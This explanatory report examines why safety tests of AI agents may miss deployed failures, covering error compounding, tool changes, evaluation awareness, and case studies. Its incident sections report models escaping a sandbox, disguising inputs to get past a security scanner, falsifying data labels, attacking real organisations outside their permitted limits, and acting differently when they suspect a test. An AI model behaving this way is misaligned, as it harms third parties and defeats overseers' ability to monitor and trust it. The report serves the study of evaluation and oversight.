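Ross and Bagnell's formula is an upper bound, and in many tasks the extra cost is smaller. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) notes that some problems do produce quadratic growth, but it also gives a tighter bound for programs whose mistakes an expert could correct. If ε is the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches, and one mistake adds at most u to the cost that an expert would incur from there, the extra cost over a task of length T is at most uTε. For a fixed u, this bound grows only in proportion to T. Whether the office agent's mistakes can be corrected depends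 on the action. It can easily correct a draft email, but it may be unable to recover a payment to the wrong account.

The theorem concerns imitation, but developers now also train agents by letting them practise tasks and rewarding good results, which exposes them to some of their own mistakes before release. Even so, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

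The office agent's test allows for some of this. The evaluators ran whole scripted tasks, so they could see when an error grew over several steps and ended in a harmful action, which a test of isolated steps would have missed. But they could see only the situations that the agent reached in a simulated office, and only for the length of those tasks.

### The chance of a clean run

If each step an agent takes is safe with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that it completes T steps without an unsafe one is pᵀ, as with whole tasks in a test. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the agent has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely. At 99.99% per step, that chance is about 90%.

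Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the task length at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

If a system gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of finishing a task without an error falls to half after about 693 steps. That number of steps rises steeply as per-step reliability approaches 100%, so a small improvement per step can make much longer tasks possible. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time, measuring a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute of that length, an agent's success rate has a half-life, meaning that it halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed number of minutes.

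The figure of 37% can be far too low if unsafe steps are concentrated in a few tasks. If an agent takes only unsafe steps in one task out of 1,000 and only safe steps in the others, its steps are still 99.9% safe on average, but 99.9% of its runs contain no unsafe steps. Real failures also cluster, though much less neatly. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, has run agents several times on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of these sets, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. These figures concern success rather than safety, but they suggest that an agent fails some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

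METR's results for tasks of different lengths also don't fit a constant risk of failure. Ord's model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% length was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% length. Some researchers inferred from success curves like this that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao proves that the curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

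The estimate of 37% can also be too high, especially if the developer measured the 99.9% on short tasks. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next step. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 of 800 when the same steps formed the first half of a 48-step chain. The second half was even harder, and the share of runs with all 48 steps correct was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if both halves had been equally difficult. A second model also did worse on the same early steps in a longer task. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small models and artificial tasks, but an office agent also accumulates text as it works.

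Sinha and colleagues found that steps also depend on one another because errors in a model's record can lead to more errors. They asked models to keep a running total and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models showed this effect too, but models trained to reason before answering did not. The effect does not change the chance of an error-free run, since it begins only after an error, but it increases the number of errors after the first, which matters when each error could send a mistaken payment.

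### Equal scores, different behaviour

Systems that perform equally well in a test can respond differently when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but have learned different ways of doing so. They trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. The copies had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs but varied much more on corrupted ones, such as pixelated images. Models that examined photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data.

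Two versions of the office agent could differ in the same way. One might check the account number on an invoice against the company's records, while the other checks only that the supplier's name looks right. If names and account numbers always match in the scripted tasks, both versions will pass all 3,000. But they will behave differently when a fraudster sends an invoice under a real supplier's name.

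In one well-documented medical case, a model's test results did not carry over to practice. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined its warnings for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the study found 63%.

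At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays in which patients developed sepsis, or 67%. Yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. Some of the gap from Epic's figures may be due to different definitions of sepsis and its onset rather than to differences between patients. The model also only made predictions and could not act. But its developer had tested it on real medical records, which are closer to actual use than scripted tasks are, and the published figures were still a poor guide for this hospital.

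### Agents whose tools changed

Researchers have recently begun to measure what happens when the tools or software around an agent change but the model stays the same. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) added outdated examples to the tools' descriptions, renamed the fields that a model had to fill in, and offered extra tools with similar descriptions. None of these changes altered the correct action. Across two sets of tasks, totalling 500, the changes caused Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to fail 67 tasks that it had previously got right. The extra tools caused most of these failures.

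In all but two of those 67 failures, the call was invalid or incomplete, so an ordinary program could detect the problem. When such a program described the error and let the model try again, the model recovered from 52 of the 67. This is partly reassuring for the office agent, because a payment tool would reject a payment with no account number. The other two failures are more worrying because the calls were valid but wrong. The researchers invented the changes, but nine of 11 real updates they checked from the software companies Notion and Stripe were similar.

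Larger changes are harder to handle. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) takes agents through six successive states of a large collection of tools, as updates refine, split or merge them. The best system completed 42.3% of the tasks. A low success rate in a changing environment does not measure how many failures the changes caused, and failing a task is often harmless. Some combinations remain largely unstudied. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) identifies one relevant to any office agent with a memory, in which a tool changes but the agent's notes still describe the old version.

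In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) measured harmful behaviour directly. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first on their own and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. Each model had three attempts at each request, and one harmful answer was enough to count against it. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests. The table shows how many percentage points each harness added or removed when the requests included no attempt to trick the model.

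| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

None of the harnesses made GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, more likely to comply with a plain request. But in a harness it was more vulnerable to an automated attacker that kept rewording each request in response to the model's answers. This attack succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% inside a harness. Individual figures may be somewhat off because GPT-5.5, one of the four models tested, judged all the answers. The researchers do not know which parts of the harnesses caused the increase. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the logic connecting them changes.

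### One new tool for the office agent

If the developer gives the office agent its file-sharing tool a month after release, the 3,000 clean tasks are still evidence about the old agent, but the upper limit of 0.1% no longer applies to the new one without evidence that the old behaviour carries over.

The earlier test results might still partly apply. If the agent uses the new tool in 2% of its tasks and behaves exactly as before in the rest, those other tasks can add no more than 0.1% to the harm rate. With no evidence about the tasks that involve the tool, the developer has to allow for harm in all of them, which raises the upper limit to 2.1%, or 4,200 harmful actions a day. The developer could then test the new tool on 3,000 tasks that represent its real use. If none caused harm, the harm rate in such tasks would be at most about 0.1%, and they would add almost nothing to the total.

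This argument holds only if the agent behaves exactly as before whenever it doesn't use the new tool. It may not, since Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that adding tools caused failures in tasks that did not need them. The developer could check this by rerunning a sample of the old tasks with the new tool available. That would take much less work than starting again, but it would still be a new test.

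The new tool may not make the agent dangerous. Engineers constantly put products into conditions that nobody tried in advance, and most of those products work. A change can even make a system safer. With the CACTUS harness, the automated attacker's success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 56% to 36%. But it is hard to predict whether a change will make a system more or less safe. GPT-5.2's result on plain requests was 2% without a harness. When Lee and colleagues put it into harnesses, the result stayed at 2% in STELLA but rose to 72% in DrugAgent.

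## What if the system behaves differently because it is being tested?

Suppose the office agent's scripted tasks match its real ones in kind and frequency, and nobody changes its model, tools or permissions after release. The clean test could still mislead if the agent recognises that the mailboxes are fake and so takes more care. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to judge, rightly or wrongly, that someone is testing it.

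A model can respond only to what is in its prompt, so it can treat a scripted task differently from a real one only if the prompts differ. The difference may be irrelevant to the work. For example, a scripted invoice could pose exactly the same problem as a real one but come from a supplier that does not exist. The agent could then handle the two tasks differently, even though an evaluator would consider them identical.

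If the agent recognises 90% of the 3,000 scripted tasks as tests and never does harm in those, only the other 300 show how it acts when it takes a task to be real. If those 300 are otherwise typical, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the harm rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. In an office where the agent takes every task to be real, that would allow 2,000 harmful actions a day rather than 200. If the agent recognises all 3,000 tasks as tests, the clean result sets no limit on harm in use, and another 300,000 tasks of the same kind would not help.

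### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and the easiest sign of recognition to check for is a remark there such as "this appears to be a test", which models sometimes make. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers look for signs of this in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Even when a model does mention a test, it may not change what it does.

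A model's internal signs of recognizing a test often don't match what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. For each, it built a detector from the difference between the model's activations on prompts that mentioned a real user and on prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. In every model, the detector told benchmark questions from real chats better than chance. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested. Prompt by prompt, the correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

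Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, the safety report published with it. In 6.5% of the turns Anthropic examined, the model's activations suggested awareness of being tested but its text did not. The text alone suggested it in 0.8% of turns, and both did in 0.3%. An evaluator who read only the text would have missed most of the suspected cases. Anthropic still believed, based on the rarity of this awareness and other evidence, that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations.

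A model can also recognise that it is being tested and act on this without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then repeatedly regenerated one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7.0% more often in tests, and in a smaller replication with another model the gap was 65.3%. The experiment shows that behaviour can depend on unstated recognition, but because the researchers trained this harmless habit into the models, it does not show how often this happens in models without such training.

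A model's behavior also depends on what it infers is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the open model Qwen3-32B's responses to a set of safety prompts. When the model's reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A single figure for how often a model mentions testing would combine these two cases, even though one is associated with more compliance and the other with less. *Why Did My Model Do That?* also distinguishes inferring which property is being tested from only noticing that the environment seems artificial.

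### How well models recognise tests

The first systematic measurement was *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham, Edkins and colleagues. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. The best result was 83% overall and 95% for transcripts of agents at work, on the same measure as in the sepsis study, on which guessing scores 50%. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, reports these figures and updates the method.

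The researchers' own set contains 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a real need or to test the model. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well with one could do little better than chance with another. Results on the same measure ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

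Some of this apparent skill has little to do with recognising tests. All the judges, whichever company built them, tended to rate transcripts from Claude models as more like real use. Which model produced a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Li and colleagues also point out that asking a model about testing may itself suggest the idea. They treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

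Researchers can count how often models mention testing unprompted. This avoids asking a leading question, but it misses cases where a model detects a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such counts from two sets of tests. In one, OpenAI used a simulated workspace to rerun coding tasks from its staff's past work. In the other, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, ran its own scenarios.

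| Setting | Model | Share of runs that mention being in a test |
|---|---|---|
| The original coding work at OpenAI | Several models | 0.76% |
| The same work in simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same work in simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

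In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. Ten thousand runs are enough to show that the behaviour was rare for Astra in that scenario. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra mentioned testing so often and Apollo had only three days to test it.

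Other evaluators have reacted in the same way. Anthropic left the full results of three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, out of its report on Claude Haiku 4.5. It explained that the model had often mentioned being in a test, so its behaviour might not represent what it would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that, for the same reason, declined to give any formal assessment of another leading model's alignment.

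### Experiments that change what a model believes

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which models that mention a test also tend to refuse more requests and get better safety scores. But the prompts could explain both, since a crude request for a weapon may look like a test and also be easy to refuse. To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, researchers have to change whether a model appears to believe it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

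The simplest way to check whether a model behaves differently when tested is to tell it that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers in a task about bets and donations, then added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all the models mentioned testing more often, and their bias fell greatly. The added sentence might have worked partly as a hint to be careful, so this result does not prove that a model would behave the same way if it recognised a test without being told.

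Researchers can also alter a model's activations while it works, which they call steering. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognising tests had been restraining it. However, the same activity might help a model notice real dangers. Suppressing it might lead an office agent to pay more fraudulent invoices, whether or not the agent thought about tests.

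Editing a model's written reasoning has given mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about testing changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that editing the reasoning had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

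A more detailed experiment was based on a real incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside systems during a security exercise that was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing a malicious software package, and added signs to the transcript that the surrounding systems were real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whether the added signs suggested a real system or a fake one. When Anthropic instead inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

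The model's statements about whether its situation was real were therefore a poor guide to its behavior, except when the evidence was unambiguous. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models can detect, more often than chance, text that someone has inserted or edited in their earlier output. Editing a transcript to make it look more real, as these experiments do, might therefore give the model new evidence that it is artificial.

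### When a test makes a model look worse

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that models that recognise a test may try to pass it, but may also comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake. In its experiments, steering open reasoning models towards or away from test awareness affected safety differently from model to model. An evaluator who finds that a model has recognised a test therefore cannot assume that the measured harm rate is too low.

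The opposite error is a serious possibility in simulations that Anthropic built in 2026 to study the Mythos 5 incident and others like it. Each model faced a hacking exercise, set on a realistic simulated internet, that it could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Out of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into someone else's system.

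Mythos 5 treated the situation as at least partly unreal in every harmful run. In 76% of those runs, it reasoned that the whole environment was a simulation. In the other 24%, it took the infrastructure to be real but dismissed the people or programs it met as bots or actors. The two newer models did severe harm only when they said their environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do severe harm when they did reach it.

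The models were right that the environment was simulated, which makes the results hard to interpret. If a model does severe harm only when it thinks a situation is unreal, then

harm rate in use = (share of real situations it takes to be unreal) × (harm rate in those situations)

A simulation provides some evidence about how often a model does harm when it takes a situation to be unreal, but it can't show how often the model mistakes a real situation for a fake one. Suppose two models each do severe harm in half of the situations they take to be unreal. If one mistakes 1 in 1,000 real situations for fake ones and the other mistakes half of them, their harm rates in use would be 0.05% and 25%. Both models could still produce the same results in simulation.

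Such mistakes may not be rare. Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation during the original incident. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations. The formula also assumes that the stated belief comes before the decision to act. If a model first settles on a plan and then finds reasons to call the situation fake, its statements are weak evidence of what would stop it.

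The rates are also uncertain because an AI auditor ran each simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic thinks the rates are therefore probably higher than a fixed scenario would have produced. The auditor also wrote the messages that supposedly came from humans, which could have revealed the simulation. Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks and unclear limits occur together in real use.

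The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that in the institute's simulated hacking challenges, the model attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute said that the results would be notably weaker evidence about real situations if the model attacked only targets that it correctly judged to be simulated, and it has started further experiments to find out whether this was the case.

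### How much of the effect is real?

Evidence that models recognise tests is open to doubt, because benchmark questions differ in format from ordinary chats. A detector meant to find this recognition in a model's internal signals may have learned only to spot multiple-choice questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) checked this by putting benchmark questions in chat format and ordinary chats in benchmark format. The detectors failed to carry over to the reformatted prompts, and their signals largely followed the format. This weakens the claim that such a signal shows that a model knows it is being tested. But an agent that behaves differently whenever a task has the format of a benchmark would still mislead its evaluators, even if it had no concept of testing.

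Poorly designed scenarios can also cause much of the awareness that evaluators observe. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open models in scenarios that tempted them to misbehave, and found almost no stated awareness in most scenarios. Where it appeared, it depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the details were. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated stated awareness, even in capable models. Some published rates may therefore reflect the test's design as much as the model's behavior.

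Evidence that recognition changes behaviour is also uneven. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models' ability to detect a test was only weakly linked to changes in their behaviour, although it studied those changes in depth in just one model. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models but "only modest behavioral effects". *Value Leakage* offers an argument against hidden awareness in its own task. Telling the models that they were in a test reduced their bias, which should not have happened if they had already assumed it. The bias they showed without being told was therefore probably not meant for evaluators.

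In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement, OpenAI compared the models on only the tasks in which neither had mentioned being in a test. The reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness does not explain it. The models may still have recognized some of these tests without saying so, and that might explain the improvement.

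The same doubt applies to Astra's most striking clean result, which comes from a test that tempted models to attack a system outside their assigned target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the setting was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI's system card says this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from realising that the other system was a trap. Sol's reasoning did discuss how the trap was built, yet Sol still attacked it in many runs. Recognising a trap is therefore not enough to make a model behave well, but Astra might still have behaved worse if it had thought the situation was real.

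Even if research showed convincingly that recognising a test usually has small effects on behaviour, an effect too small to notice in most experiments could still matter for the office agent. Its developer has promised fewer than one harmful action in 100,000 tasks. The agent might do harm in one task in a million when it recognised a test and in one in 10,000 when it did not. It would then almost certainly pass all 3,000 scripted tasks but cause about 20 harmful actions a day in deployment. To detect the difference, the developer would need many thousands of tasks that the agent believed were real, and a way to confirm that it believed this.

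## What have tested systems done that their tests missed?

In four well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, developers tested an AI system and later found it doing something the tests had not revealed. Two cases involve agents built on language models, one a chatbot, and one a fleet of driverless cars. Much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, so it is fairly detailed about causes but gives little indication of how common such failures are.

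### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited, monitored use by the company's own staff of a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During that use, the model did several things that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI does not list those evaluations, but it warns that tests meant for models with shorter tasks may miss unwanted actions by long-running models.

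In one incident, an AI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which told entrants to submit results to a public page. The model was working in a sandbox, a set of restrictions meant to block outside access, but after about an hour it found a weakness and posted its result. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the new method, and six later record entries cite it.

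An evaluator who ended this run after half an hour would have recorded that the model stayed inside its sandbox. A model that keeps trying is more likely to get out. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the model has about a 10% chance of getting out within ten attempts and about a 95% chance within 300.

In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised what the scanner was looking for and carried on. It stated in its reasoning and to the user that it was bypassing the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is one that nobody would approve.

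OpenAI noticed these problems through its monitoring of the model's use and paused access. It then wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole trajectories and can pause a session. After testing these changes, it restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It did not say how many tasks the model completed in that time, so readers cannot use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention.

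The original evaluations did not predict the model's behaviour because its good conduct on shorter tasks did not carry over to tasks lasting hours or days.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve hidden information. It also audits the models' behaviour in simulated scenarios designed to draw out misconduct. In four incidents in 2026, including the attack by Claude Mythos 5 on outside systems described in the previous section, a capture-the-flag exercise went wrong and the audits had given no warning.

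In all four, the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet accessible. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released models. They attacked real organisations in seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
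|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company in four runs, and in at least one downloaded user data and deleted records |
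| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically partway through | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company's name |

Anthropic did not notice any of this at the time. It started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. The two affected organisations it could reach had not detected the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search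 had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic says its audits had never included a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no intended solution within its limits. In an ordinary exercise, a model can succeed without leaving the closed network, so evaluators never see what it does when it can only succeed by leaving.

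Experiments on the transcripts suggest why both conditions mattered. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said so about only 1% of them. A test using isolated pieces of evidence would therefore have made the model look good at recognising the real internet.

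The research model's behaviour was also partly due to having no permitted way to finish the task or quit. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In replays that started just after the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. An audit in which the model could finish or quit would probably have missed the original behaviour.

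Anthropic's explanation fits some incidents better than others. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a package was the intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise. In all four incidents, the models met conditions that the audit scenarios did not cover, including conditions created by mistakes in the tests.

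### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The case is less direct evidence about agents, because GPT-4o was answering questions rather than carrying out long tasks, but the tests before this release were more varied than a set of scripted tasks.

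OpenAI had run safety evaluations on the update and tested it with sets of prompts covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Expert staff had also spent time talking to the model. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the old version. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

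The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could clearly see the problem from early use and user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a short-lived fault could reach a very large number of them.

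Unlike the office agent's scripted tasks, the user trial involved real people asking their own questions. It failed because it measured whether users liked the responses. OpenAI had assumed that responses users liked were good for them, but people often like agreement. The update had also added users' ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy. The model was therefore evaluated partly on the same kind of approval it had been trained to get. A larger trial with the same measures would only have measured that approval more precisely.

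The developer of an office agent could make the same mistake by counting satisfied users. People might give high ratings to an agent that pays every invoice immediately, because they would not see that it had stopped checking the account numbers.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Its driving software had covered more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for such buses.

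Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After this change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and so move the car off. The old feature caused the problem only in combination with the new prediction method, so this was an interaction failure, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

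Waymo did not explain in the filing how it had tested the August release. Its monitoring of the fleet identified the first known event, on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a news report about a car in Atlanta that drove round a stopped bus, also on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. After what the company called successful validation, it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions related to the behaviour.

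Violations continued after the update. The Austin school district said Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). Waymo tested its software around the district's buses that month (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), but another of its cars passed a bus on 12 January 2026.

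In the January incident, the Waymo car stopped correctly, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

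The number of incidents depends on who counted and what they counted. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites the Austin district's first total. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives a later total, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the Atlanta figure.

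| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, on opening its investigation in October 2025 | Incidents then on file | 1 |
| Austin school district, by late November 2025 | Violations involving its buses | 19 |
| Waymo, in its December 2025 recall filing | Citations it linked to the defect | 12 |
| Austin school district, by mid-January 2026 | Violations involving its buses | 24 |
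| Atlanta public schools, as reported in November 2026 | Violations recorded | 6 |

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) says that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

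A feature that had behaved well for a long time stopped doing so after another part of the software changed. In January, at least, validating the software did not validate the whole service, which included a person who could give the car a wrong answer. The causes of the other incidents after the update are still under investigation.

### Why published failures give no rate

These cases prove that tests can miss serious failures, but they cannot show how often this happens. People learn of a failure only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and each step is more likely for some failures than for others.

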